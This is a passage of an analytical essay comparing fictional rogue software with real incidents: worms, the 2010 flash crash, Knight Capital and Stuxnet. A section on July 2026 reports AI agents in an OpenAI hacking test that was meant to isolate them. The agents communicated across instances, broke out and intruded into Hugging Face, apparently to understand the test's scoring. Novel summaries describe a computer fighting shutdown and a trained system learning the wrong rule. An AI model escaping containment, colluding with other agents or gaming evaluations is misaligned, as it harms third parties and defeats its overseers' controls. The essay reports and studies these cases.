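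VIXAL-4 foresees Rajamani's death and chooses it as a way to keep trading, so it intends the harm. It can intend harm without hating him or feeling anything.

### Does the program say that it is alive?

Hoffmann burns the warehouse and is badly hurt. Quarry then discovers that VIXAL-4 is still trading and has made a huge profit from the crash, and he decides to let it run the company. Plot summaries usually add that the program declares itself alive.

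The novel applies the word "alive" to the company. Earlier in the book, the fund's offices display a slogan, reproduced in The National's review, which predicts that the company of the future will have no paper, carry no inventory and be entirely digital, and ends by announcing that this company "has arrived". In the last chapter's version, quoted in the 2015 review essay, the company of the future will have no workers and no managers, and will be "a digital entity" and "alive".

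On its own, the slogan is weak evidence of a mind. A program could produce the second version by replacing a few words of the first, much as spam programs vary their messages. A tapeworm is alive without being conscious, and a chatbot can print threats that it doesn't mean. The choice of words is better evidence than the claim to be alive, because the new slogan removes workers and managers, and the program has just shown that it no longer needs them.

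The essay also quotes Hoffmann, who built VIXAL-4, describing it as "purely mechanical", without emotion or conscience, and with no purpose except to survive by accumulating money. This description doesn't make the program mindless, because a man without emotion or conscience can still plan a murder. Hoffmann denies that the program has feelings, but it needs only understanding to cause the death in the lift shaft.

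Hoffmann is also fond of the program. Harris describes a character in the warehouse who is moved as a parent might be on seeing a child "unselfconsciously at large in the world". Tonkin (2011), in *Robert Harris*, a newspaper article about the novel, attributes this feeling to Quarry, apparently by mistake, since Hoffmann is the one who goes there to destroy the computers. If anything, "unselfconsciously" suggests that the program is not self-aware.

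Readers disagree. Nitzan and Bichler say that the algorithm "has become self-aware". The 2015 essay takes the subject to be a machine that no longer needs human intervention, rather than a machine becoming human or a human becoming a machine. Jones, in *It's alive!*, a post on the London Review of Books blog, groups the novel with older stories about sentient computers taking over the world, though this computer's weapon is the financial markets rather than nuclear bombs.

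Kirkus Reviews allowed that the novel might be about human paranoia. The evidence supports that reading for a surprisingly long time. Hoffmann has been mentally ill and has had a blow to the head, and according to the records, he ordered the book and the cameras himself. A detective could reasonably conclude that he did it all and forgot. The ending counts against the paranoia reading, because Hoffmann is in hospital when Quarry finds the program still trading, and Quarry has no history of delusions.

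VIXAL-4 stops being mindless well before the slogan appears. It understands people well enough to deceive, recruit and kill them. The novel leaves open whether it is conscious, and nothing in the plot depends on the answer.

### Orwell's subject and Shelley's plot

Harris set out to write about a corporation that threatens freedom, not a machine with a mind. He told Glor in *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris*, an interview for CBS News, that he had wanted for more than 12 years to write a *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for the twenty-first century, in which the threat came from "a private corporation using new technology". He decided to set it in finance after Lehman Brothers failed, and he had just begun writing when the crash of 6 May 2010 happened.

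Parts of that project survive in the novel. The fund fines employees who bring in paper or pens. Hoffmann boasts that it buys its security, accounting and legal advice from outside so that it can be as "frictionless as possible". The cameras in his house serve the same purpose as Orwell's telescreens. But the man under surveillance is a billionaire who owns the company, and the public hardly appears. Nitzan and Bichler point to a moment when Hoffmann, in his chauffeured Mercedes, fails to notice the people waiting for a bus, who would be the main characters in a *Nineteen Eighty-Four* about finance.

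The plot comes from *Frankenstein*, which Harris told NPR was also on his mind. The first chapter has an epigraph from Mary Shelley about the danger of acquiring knowledge. She began her novel beside Lake Geneva, where Hoffmann lives, and Tonkin notes that some of Harris's names allude to the friends who stayed with her at the Villa Diodati. Jones and The National's reviewer trace the hero's surname to E. T. A. Hoffmann, the German author of stories about automata and dolls. Penguin Random House advertises the book with a USA Today line that gives it the body of *Frankenstein* and the head of HAL.

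Harris's use of the Frankenstein plot explains much of what VIXAL-4 does to its maker, Hoffmann. Shelley's creature can speak and reason, and it has a motive to hunt down the people Frankenstein loves, because he abandoned it and later refused to make it a companion. Nobody has wronged VIXAL-4, and Hoffmann lost a job rather than restrain its predecessor. Harris still has the program torment Hoffmann, in ways that profit can't explain.

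Orthofer thought this wasted a good premise about trading. He found the automated markets frightening enough, but said that a runaway artificial intelligence turned the novel into reassuring science fiction, which readers could dismiss as something that can't happen here. Critics of villain framing make much the same complaint.

Harris had a case for making the trading program a villain. In May 2021 he told the Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that Orwell had considered writing *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as non-fiction, based on a theory of management (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). By inventing Winston Smith instead, Orwell made the argument last for generations. A thriller about an unnoticed pricing error would also have sold fewer copies than one with a man sharpening knives in the kitchen. But a villain suited Orwell's subject because it was a state that means to crush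 people. Harris told NPR that the network of computers behind modern finance is "not alive in any recognizable sense" and yet determines how people live. He gave that network a will when he turned it into VIXAL-4.

### Program, inventor, partner or fund

VIXAL-4 is mainly to blame for the attack on Hoffmann and for Rajamani's death, since no human wanted either. Brunner's and Suarez's programs, by contrast, have human creators who are responsible for what the programs do. VIXAL-4 also departs much further from its maker's wishes, but it can do so only because Harris gave it a mind.

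Hoffmann is reckless. He had seen at CERN that such a program would spread, and he built another one with billions of dollars to spend. He also designed it to gain from other people's panic, though he didn't mean it to cause one. He kills Karp in a struggle and arranges the room to look like a suicide. Still, he is the only person who tries to stop VIXAL-4, and he nearly dies trying.

Quarry behaves worse, because he knows more when he makes his choice. He dismissed the one executive who objected to the risks. By the end he has seen what the program can do, and he responds with what Harris calls "the slightest bow of obeisance". His position resembles Sebeck's in the Texas cemetery, but Sebeck had some hope of a better society. Langley notes that Quarry measures the program's success in fittings for his yacht. He doesn't intend any particular death, but he accepts whatever the program does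 next because it makes him money.

Adrian Tchaikovsky, a science fiction novelist who gave evidence alongside Harris, told the Lords committee that he fears this kind of evasion rather than a robot uprising. Robots, he said, give people "a distance and a plausible deniability", so that someone can do terrible things and then say that the robot must have gone wrong. Quarry could give a regulator the same excuse, and it would be partly true.

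Hoffmann makes a similar excuse for the program. He reflects that nobody could pass judgement on VIXAL-4 any more than on a shark, because "It was simply behaving like a hedge fund." This shifts the blame from the program to the fund whose purpose it was carrying out. The shark comparison doesn't excuse Hoffmann, Quarry and their investors, because they chose to set up the fund and put money into it.

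Nitzan and Bichler take the shark passage as an example of how automatic investment lets capitalists feel that they aren't responsible for their actions. In their theory, capitalism is a system of power in which every owner must try to grow faster than the average, and Hoffmann is a puppet of that system rather than a free inventor. They argue that VIXAL-4 may break out of its box but is "anything but autonomous", because it still serves capital's purpose of accumulating more than others do.

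This theory explains the trading very well, including the abandoned hedges, the profit from the crash and Quarry's surrender to a program that shares his goals. It can't explain the Darwin book, because a gift that leads the owner to burn down his own computers doesn't benefit capital. It also leaves each person with very little blame. If everyone from Hoffmann to the smallest investor is a cog, the theory gives nobody a reason to behave differently.

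Langley's objection is political. He accepts that financial markets are monstrous, but thinks that "Frankenstein finance", the image of a creature that has escaped its makers, leaves people feeling powerless. He wants critics to show that finance is fragile and contingent, because it depends on particular machines, rules and people, which the public can argue about and change. In the novel, Hoffmann's only remedy is a fire, and it fails. Nobody asks a regulator to ban short selling, as American regulators did for financial shares in September 2008.

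Harris's later remarks partly support Langley. He told NPR that no world leader had a grip on the financial markets, which were "too big, too fast". He told the Lords that the novel wasn't a political statement, and compared technology to something that had escaped from Pandora's box. Asked what should follow from such warnings, he said he didn't know what legislation could do about people's growing dependence on technology. He also said that his greatest worry was human beings.

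Yet an automatic safeguard helped control the real crash that happened on the day the novel is set. Tonkin recounts that a lock halted trading in Chicago, and that the market recovered most of its losses within an hour. The lock was as mindless as any program in these novels, and it worked because someone had decided in advance when trading should stop.

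## What has real software done that its makers did not intend?

VIXAL-4 departs from Hoffmann's wishes mainly because Harris gives it a mind, but real software has often gone wrong without having one. Programmers have misjudged how fast a program would spread, left old code where new code could trigger it, and released programs into markets without foreseeing how the many other programs there would react. People have still tended to look for someone who intended the damage.

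### Creeper, the worm that behaved

In 1971, four years before *The Shockwave Rider* was published, Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, the first well-known program to move through a network by itself. Thomas worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a company that helped to build ARPANET, and he wanted to show that a running program could move from one computer to another. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper started to print a file on one machine, stopped, and found another machine with the same operating system, Tenex. It then sent itself there, with a record of how far it had got, and continued.

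Thomas's version of Creeper ran on one computer at a time. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote another that sometimes left a copy behind, which makes it a worm in the modern sense. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. In Brunner's novel, Haflinger similarly writes a worm to destroy Fluckner's, though Brunner may never have heard of Reaper.

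Creeper's only visible effect was a printed message that invited people to catch it. At most 28 machines on ARPANET ran Tenex, and their operators were taking part in the experiment. Tomlinson said much later that Creeper had no unintended effects.

### A hundred dead machines

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, which had more than 100 small computers, called Altos, on one local network. At night most of them only tested their own memory. Around 1979 the two men began writing programs that could spread across these idle machines, use them for a large calculation and release them in the morning.

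They had already compared such a program to the monster in the film *The Blob*, which grows by absorbing whatever it reaches. A colleague told them about Brunner's novel when they began their experiments, so Brunner gave them the name but not the whole idea. They open their paper with Haflinger's boast that nobody can kill his masterpiece, and call an all-powerful tapeworm "quite beyond our current capabilities".

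A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer. To add a segment, an existing one checked the other machines in turn for an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm. It couldn't take over a machine that somebody was using. The segments also sent one another regular reports, and if one stopped reporting, the rest treated it as failed and replaced it.

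If every segment reports to every other, a worm with *n* segments sends *n*(*n* − 1) messages in each round. That is six messages for three segments, but 9,900 for 100. Shoch and Hupp mostly ran small worms, so this was not a problem. They left out the code for writing to disks so that a worm couldn't erase the work of someone who had left a disk in an idle machine.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines crashed in the morning. When somebody restarted one, it briefly ran its memory test, then the worm took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly.

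If they were right, the worm's repair routine caused the damage by working as designed. The worm was missing a segment, so it loaded its program into an idle machine. The faulty program crashed the machine, so the worm was still missing a segment and tried the next one. If each attempt took a minute, one missing segment would crash 100 machines in an hour and 40 minutes.

Some of the affected computers were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell which machines were still running segments of the worm. Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about losing control of a worm and had prepared for it. They sent out a special message that ordered every segment to stop, and every segment did, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

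Haflinger's worm also replaces missing segments, and Brunner treats this as its great strength. He doesn't consider what happens if the spare copy is bad. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) summarizes a novel that does consider this, David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One*. Its plot resembles Benford's story about VIRUS and VACCINE, except that noise on a telephone line alters VIRUS until the cure no longer works. Gerrold's scientist still meant to do harm, whereas Shoch and Hupp wanted to use spare computers.

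They found other ways for a worm to grow too large. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the device that joins the cable's two halves. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a new one on another machine. When the connection returns, four machines are running a worm meant for two, although each segment responded correctly to the information it had.

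Shoch and Hupp added more checks, including a rule that a segment should destroy itself if it repeatedly failed to receive messages from the others. They also wrote a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits. After that the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, and one ran for more than a month. One spread a cartoon to screens around the building each day, and another telephoned people to wake them up. A third helped test the network's connections on as many as 120 machines.

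A worm can have the "built-in limits" that Haflinger promises. But Shoch and Hupp worked out their limits by watching a worm fail on a network they could control, while Haflinger releases his worm into every bank and government office in the country on the first attempt.

The Xerox programmers had crashed machines in their own building, so there was no culprit to look for. In 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* nevertheless told the story as a thriller. It opened with publicity for Theodore Roszak's forthcoming *Bugs*, "A Novel of Terror in the Computer Age", and presented the Xerox worm as a sign that reality was ahead of fiction. It called the worm "aggressively invasive" and said it destroyed whatever programs were running on the computers it invaded. By Shoch and Hupp's account, the worm entered only idle machines, where the only program to displace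 was a memory test. The newspaper did reassure readers that the worm couldn't escape, because it worked only with one kind of computer and network.

### What makes a program a worm

Programmers disagreed about whether the definition of "worm" should depend on the maker's intention. Spafford distinguished a worm, which runs by itself, from a virus, which adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. After the Morris worm of 1988, some people wanted to call it a virus because it was destructive, and to keep "worm" for useful programs like those at Xerox.

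Spafford replied that people often can't tell what a program's author intended and disagree even about whether its effects were destructive, so he classified programs by how they spread. Popular usage, however, links the word *worm* to intent. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, traces the word from Brunner through Xerox and adds that it now has a bad name because people assume that only malicious hackers write worms.

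### One in seven

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he had found several security flaws in networked computers. He meant to demonstrate them with a program that would spread widely but use too little of each computer's time to be noticed.

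Many copies on one computer would slow it down and expose the worm. Morris therefore programmed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy, and not to copy itself if the reply was yes. Because anyone could keep it out by programming a computer to reply yes falsely, he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes.

Even a one-in-seven chance of reinfection can overload computers if the worm contacts them often enough. Suppose the worm has reached every vulnerable computer, each copy contacts other machines *v* times an hour, and one contact in seven creates another copy. The average number of copies per machine after *t* hours is about e^(*vt*/7). If each copy makes ten contacts an hour, the number doubles every 29 minutes, and each machine holds about 70 copies after three hours. In practice, the growth slows as the computers become overloaded.

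Ignoring far fewer yes answers would also have failed under these assumptions. If the worm had ignored only one in 700, each machine would still have held about 11 copies after a week. Morris expected computers to shut down every week or two, which would have wiped out any accumulated copies. According to the court, this would have worked if he had correctly estimated how often computers would be reinfected.

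Machines around the country slowed to a halt or crashed. When Morris saw that the worm was spreading far too fast, he called a friend at Harvard, and the two sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. In *The Shockwave Rider*, Haflinger's forged order reaches the bomber in time, over a network carrying the biggest worm in history.

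Morris's rule is also relevant to Sobol's plan in *Daemon*. Like Sobol, Morris imagined how his opponents would respond and prepared a counter-move. He was right that they could fake the answer, but his counter-move did more damage than faking it could have. Morris had only one response to plan for, while Sobol plans for years of responses without making a comparable mistake.

The number of computers the worm infected is uncertain. Spafford says the internet had over 60,000 computers at the time. The programmer Paul Graham writes in his essay *The Submarine* that the usual figure of 6,000 infections began as somebody's guess that the worm had reached a tenth of them. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and system manager who helped to fight the worm, put the figure at a couple of thousand. The court estimated that the cost at each site ranged from $200 to more than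 $53,000.

Spafford reports that programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours, though some sites didn't receive them because they had disconnected from the network for safety. The worm could fully infect only two makes of computer running versions of one operating system. Stoll thought that if every computer had run that system, the worm would have disabled them all. Suarez later had this danger in mind when he complained of a monoculture.

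### A conviction without a villain

Morris released his worm deliberately, but he did not want the result. He started it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. Investigators looked for his intention in the program. Other viruses of the time usually contained some message, if only "Merry Christmas", but this one had none. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks Talk With Computer Virus Suspect*, some experts therefore thought that the programmer hadn't intended to release it.

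Prosecutors worried that they might not be able to charge Morris at all if he hadn't meant to cause havoc, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*. The law punished anyone who "intentionally" entered certain computers without authorization and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the loss as well as the entry.

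The Second Circuit disagreed. An earlier version of the law had required the offender both to enter the computer and to do the damage "knowingly." When Congress rewrote it in 1986, it mentioned intent only once, in connection with the entry. The judges conceded that a few remarks in the congressional reports favored Morris, but held that the government didn't need to show he had meant any harm. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

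Morris therefore committed a crime without being a villain. He chose to break into other people's computers, and he was legally responsible for what followed. No programmer in the novels is in that position, although Hoffmann, who had learned at CERN how such a program could spread, comes closest.

Accounts outside the court were more colorful. Schwartz, reviewing *Cyberpunk*, a book about Morris and other hackers, recalls that security experts later tried to portray Morris as "a menacing rebel". The Jargon File calls his worm "benign" but says it got out of control. Saffo (1989), in *Consensual Realities in Cyberspace*, wrote that for every computer professional who wanted Morris severely punished, another praised him. Saffo thought Morris had made an "apparently innocent error". He also met a schoolboy who kept a picture of Morris taped beside his computer.

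### The tattered copy

The schoolboy owned a dog-eared copy of *The Shockwave Rider*, and many accounts say that Morris did too. The claim about Morris comes from his mother, Anne Morris, who told the Associated Press on the Saturday after the worm's release that her son had read the novel in his teens and that it first made him wonder about computer viruses. The Los Angeles Times also quoted her as calling it "one of the most tattered books" in his room. Saffo repeated this the next year, but he was citing the newspaper, so his account adds no evidence.

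It is reasonable to believe that Morris owned a worn copy of the novel, because his mother was in a good position to know what was on his shelves and had no obvious reason to invent the detail. Whether the novel gave him the idea for the worm is less certain, since he was refusing interviews and she could only guess what he had in mind at Cornell.

He had several other possible sources. His father was a senior computer security expert at the National Security Agency, and he had spent two summers at Bell Labs, where engineers had developed the operating system he attacked. Shoch and Hupp had published their paper six years earlier. In *Happy birthday Morris worm* (Shah, 2019), a message to a mailing list on the history of Unix, the programmer Paul Winalski recalls accidentally bringing down the engineering network of his employer, Digital Equipment Corporation, with a worm in 1980. The network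 had about 100 computers. Winalski says that Morris later worked there for a summer and heard about the worm from a project leader.

Winalski was remembering events from almost 40 years before, but if he is right, Morris had heard a true story about a worm that spread out of control before he wrote his own worm. *The Shockwave Rider* would have taught him that a worm could spread everywhere, but not that it might do so against its author's wishes, because Brunner's worms don't.

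Brunner accepted a little responsibility, telling the Los Angeles Times that his novel might have been "a gunpowder trail", but he didn't blame himself for the explosion. Asked earlier whether another of his books had inspired a real kidnapping, he said that somebody is bound to invent the steam engine when it is "steam engine time". Creeper supports this view, since programmers were making such programs before he described them.

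### Selling without regard to price

Jones quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 6 per cent in around five minutes and then recovered almost as fast. A change of 1 or 2 per cent is normal for a whole day. In *The Fear Index*, published a year later, VIXAL-4 causes the crash. MacKenzie cautioned that automated trading may be no more dangerous than the human trading it replaces.

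Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September. Their account begins with a large investment fund that wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. At 2.32 in the afternoon, it started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows an index of 500 large American companies, so a seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on shares.

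The fund used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. This is a sensible rule on an ordinary day, when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May heavy trading was not a sign of this.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon wanted to get rid of them and sold them to one another, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

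The selling program counted all of that as trading. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then passed contracts around until the figure reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared. Its sales gave the other programs more contracts to pass around. The fund had once before taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, with human traders taking part and considering the price. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

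The slide stopped after the automatic lock in Chicago halted E-mini trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Individual shares continued to trade at absurd prices for some minutes. More than 20,000 trades, some at a penny a share, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It said the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while it was running, and that more than half of it went through after prices had begun to recover. The regulators' figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time trading stopped. That leaves the question of why a market that normally absorbs such an order couldn't absorb this one.

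*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual trades in the E-mini market. It classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded on the day of the crash as high-frequency traders. These traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before it. An earlier version of the paper concluded that they hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling.

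A program can therefore help cause a disaster without doing anything unusual. The fund's program and the high-frequency programs each followed their own rules, and the combination caused the crash. The fund had no reason to want a crash, because a falling price meant it got less for its contracts. In Harris's novel, by contrast, VIXAL-4 bets on the fall, so readers can tell from the profits what was behind it.

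### A culprit in Hounslow

For nearly five years, the official account of the 2010 flash crash accused no one of wrongdoing. In April 2015, the United States Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London, with fraud and market manipulation. Both the department and the CFTC said he had contributed to the crash.

Sarao had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he didn't intend to complete. The program moved the orders with the market to keep them slightly above the current price, so that nobody would accept them. Other traders saw many contracts apparently for sale and lowered their prices, which let Sarao buy cheaply. Traders call this spoofing. The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash his false orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million, and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell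 orders.

This gave the public a story that resembled the novels, in which a brilliant loner's program gave him power over trillion-dollar markets. He certainly intended to deceive people, but it is much harder to show that he caused the crash, and nobody has shown that he wanted one. He had done the same thing on many other days without a crash, and he switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

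Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the state of the market from order records. They concluded that Sarao's spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he couldn't have foreseen it. They blamed the crash on nervous market conditions combined with the fund's badly designed selling program. The regulators' 2010 report hadn't mentioned Sarao.

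Sarao may still have been one of several contributors to the crash. If buyers were already scarce, his hours of false selling orders may have made them scarcer, and a little extra selling pressure can crash a fragile market. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, neither of which required proof that he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement, in addition to the four months he had already spent in jail.

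### The eighth server

Knight Capital, an American firm that handled a large share of the trading in New York, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes how it happened.

One of Knight's programs received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the market. An old function in the program, named Power Peg, had also done this, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

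In July 2012 Knight wrote a new function and reused the switch that had once started Power Peg. A technician installed the new software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the switch started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Power Peg bought them in lots of 100, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but without a working counter it kept buying. Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty server, but they produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion worth of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion worth of others that it didn't own, losing about $10 million a minute.

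Knight's staff might have caught the fault earlier. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error and named Power Peg, but the system wasn't designed as an alarm and nobody acted on the emails. When the engineers responded, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking controls that would have caught the error or limited the loss. It didn't blame the technician, which seems right, because a firm that relies on one person never missing a server will eventually have a failure. Another trading firm took Knight over within a year.

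This closely resembles the hopeless loops in the scenes that Suarez cut, since Power Peg never received a signal that a customer's order was complete. The Daemon runs on the computers of many companies, presumably alongside old software that Sobol had never seen, yet it never has a failure like Knight's.

### The agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents in a setting that was supposed to isolate them. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

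METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

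OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do and didn't intend them to attack a real company. The agents weren't hostile to Hugging Face either. If METR is right, they broke in as a step towards another goal, as in the hypothesis of instrumental convergence. The finding is tentative, and an agent's written reasoning isn't a sure guide to why it acted, but METR's explanation fits the agents' behavior better than malice does.

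Unlike Knight's software, the agents coped with circumstances that nobody had prepared them for, and they worked together to do it. By the standard that separates Brunner's worms from VIXAL-4, those are signs of understanding. It is harder to say whether the agents intended harm. If they recognized that they were entering somebody else's computers and went ahead, they chose the intrusion as a means, even though no human did. If they did not recognize this, the intrusion was an unintended failure on a large scale.

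*The Fear Index* comes closest to this among the novels. VIXAL-4 also does things outside the task it was given, for reasons its maker has to work out afterwards. But Harris gives the program a single will and has it target one man, while about 500 of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack. Harris's program also sends its victim a book, and nothing in METR's finding would lead anyone to expect that.

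Public blame fell on OpenAI. Axios reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company. Investigating OpenAI is a fair place to start, because a company that sets up a test is responsible for keeping it contained. At the end of the novels, by contrast, no official asks Hoffmann's fund or Sobol's old employer to explain its precautions.

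### Software that did what its makers wanted

Many real programs were written to do harm. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, scrambled the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded money to restore them. The American and British governments blamed hackers working for North Korea. The worm got into computers with a tool leaked from the National Security Agency. Brunner imagined something similar in his 1975 novel, in which Fluckner attacks a church with code he probably took from a large corporation.

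Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is the nearest real counterpart to the worm at Brunner's Electric Skillet, since both are state weapons prepared in secret. It looked for the industrial equipment that Iran used to enrich uranium, gave that equipment damaging instructions and hid this from the operators, but left other machinery alone. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, and that it had temporarily put about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges out of action.

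According to the same report, a programming error then let Stuxnet out of the Iranian plant on an engineer's computer. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines, many of them in countries its makers had no interest in attacking. The makers had built in limits, including a date after which it would stop spreading. These probably reduced the harm but didn't keep the weapon secret, which its makers had badly wanted.

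NotPetya did far more damage. It spread in June 2017 from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data while displaying a fake ransom demand. It disabled the Danish shipping company Maersk and Merck, a large American drug maker. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* an estimate that the attack had cost more than $10 billion worldwide. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

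Readers of Suarez would recognize the people who released NotPetya, because they chose a victim and sent out a program that needed no further help from them. Those readers would be less likely to recognize what happened next, when Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company, was among the companies that reported an attack.

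## Have other novelists left out the person behind the program?

Four other writers began novels with software that does harm nobody ordered. James P. Hogan wrote about an accident on the Moon, Peter Watts about computers grown from brain cells, Charles Stross about a spam filter, and William Hertling about an email program. Because these novels start without a villain, each writer needed something else to hold the story together, and most introduced a culprit later.

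### A ridge on the Moon

In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), by the former computer salesman James P. Hogan, the computer network that manages much of human life receives a request to clear away a ridge on the Moon. The network has recently gained software that finds its own solutions to problems. Instead of sending earth-moving machines, as anyone would expect, it throws ore at the ridge with a mass driver, an electric catapult built to launch lunar ore into space. The bombardment removes the ridge and nearly kills the crew working there.

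The software's choice is logical given its instructions. Suppose the earth-movers would take ten days and the mass driver an hour, and the request is for speed. A program that compares plans by time and checks them against a list of prohibitions will choose the mass driver, unless the list mentions people near the ridge. Nobody gives a human contractor such a list, because he would think of the people himself. Engineers can add the missing rule after the accident, but they can't add rules for accidents nobody has imagined. If the network makes a million decisions a day, and one in ten million carries this kind of danger, there will be an accident about every ten days.

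The publisher's description of *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow* on Goodreads blames a computer that is "only logical" and lacks common sense. The failure is unintended in the strict sense, because the program has no mind and nobody wanted the crew to die.

Hogan soon moves on to the proposed remedy, a self-aware computer with judgement. Nobody knows whether people could switch such a machine off, so the computer scientist Raymond Dyer and his team install one, named Spartacus, on a space station and attack it. Dark Horse's synopsis of the manga version, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, describes escalating tests, with the station's destruction as a last resort.

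SFBook's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999) sets out the reasoning behind the tests. A true intelligence will probably be self-aware, self-awareness will probably bring a survival instinct, and a machine that wants to survive may remove the humans who can turn it off. But a reviewer on LibraryThing describes scientists who give Spartacus a strong survival instinct and then provoke it. That makes sense as a test of the worst case, but it can't show that a machine would develop the instinct by itself.

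Spartacus does gain a mind, and it kills people, but the novel still has no villain. The scientists and soldiers want to find out whether the machine is safe, and Spartacus is defending itself against things it doesn't recognize as thinking beings. The fighting ends when it realizes that they are. A lack of understanding caused the trouble on the Moon, and Hogan resolves it by supplying that understanding.

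The experiment gives Hogan an enemy and a war without malice on anyone's part, but it takes a long time to set up. The LibraryThing reviewer, who "barely" gave the book three stars, complained that the situation described on the back cover doesn't begin until almost halfway through. Baen, which reissued the novel in *Cyber Rogues*, told readers that Skynet and *The Matrix* "have got nothing on" Hogan. The comparison fits the battles on the station better than the accident on the Moon.

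### A preference for simple things

Watts, a Canadian marine biologist, published *Starfish* in 1999 and *Maelstrom* in 2001. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Watts, Peter* lists them as the first two novels of the Rifters sequence. Many of the computers in these novels are "smart gels", slabs of cultured brain cells. Engineers train a gel on examples instead of programming it, so even they may not know what rule it has learned.

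Characters in *Starfish* recall a gel that ran ventilation fans on the London Underground. It worked well until a clock on the wall broke and passengers suffocated, because the gel had learned to control the fans based on the clock rather than the people on the platform.

The gel at the center of the plot makes the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. Gels protect data against the self-copying programs that spread through the computer network. A reader on Bookclubs' *Starfish* page explains that the harmful programs are complicated and always changing, while data files are simple and structured, so the gel learns that simple is always better, though its trainers wanted it to protect the files. If they tested it on 10,000 choices between a file and a harmful program, a gel that protected files and a gel that favored whatever was simpler would both get every answer right, so the trainers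 would need a new kind of choice to tell them apart.

The Grid Authority, which runs power stations on the Pacific floor, provides that choice. Its crews are "rifters", people surgically altered to live in deep water. They live beside βehemoth, a primitive microbe that could destroy all DNA-based life if it reached land. The Authority has put a gel in control of a nuclear bomb at the site, although an explosion there would set off a devastating earthquake. According to a Kirkus review reproduced by the Iowa City Public Library, nobody at the Authority understands how the gels evaluate information.

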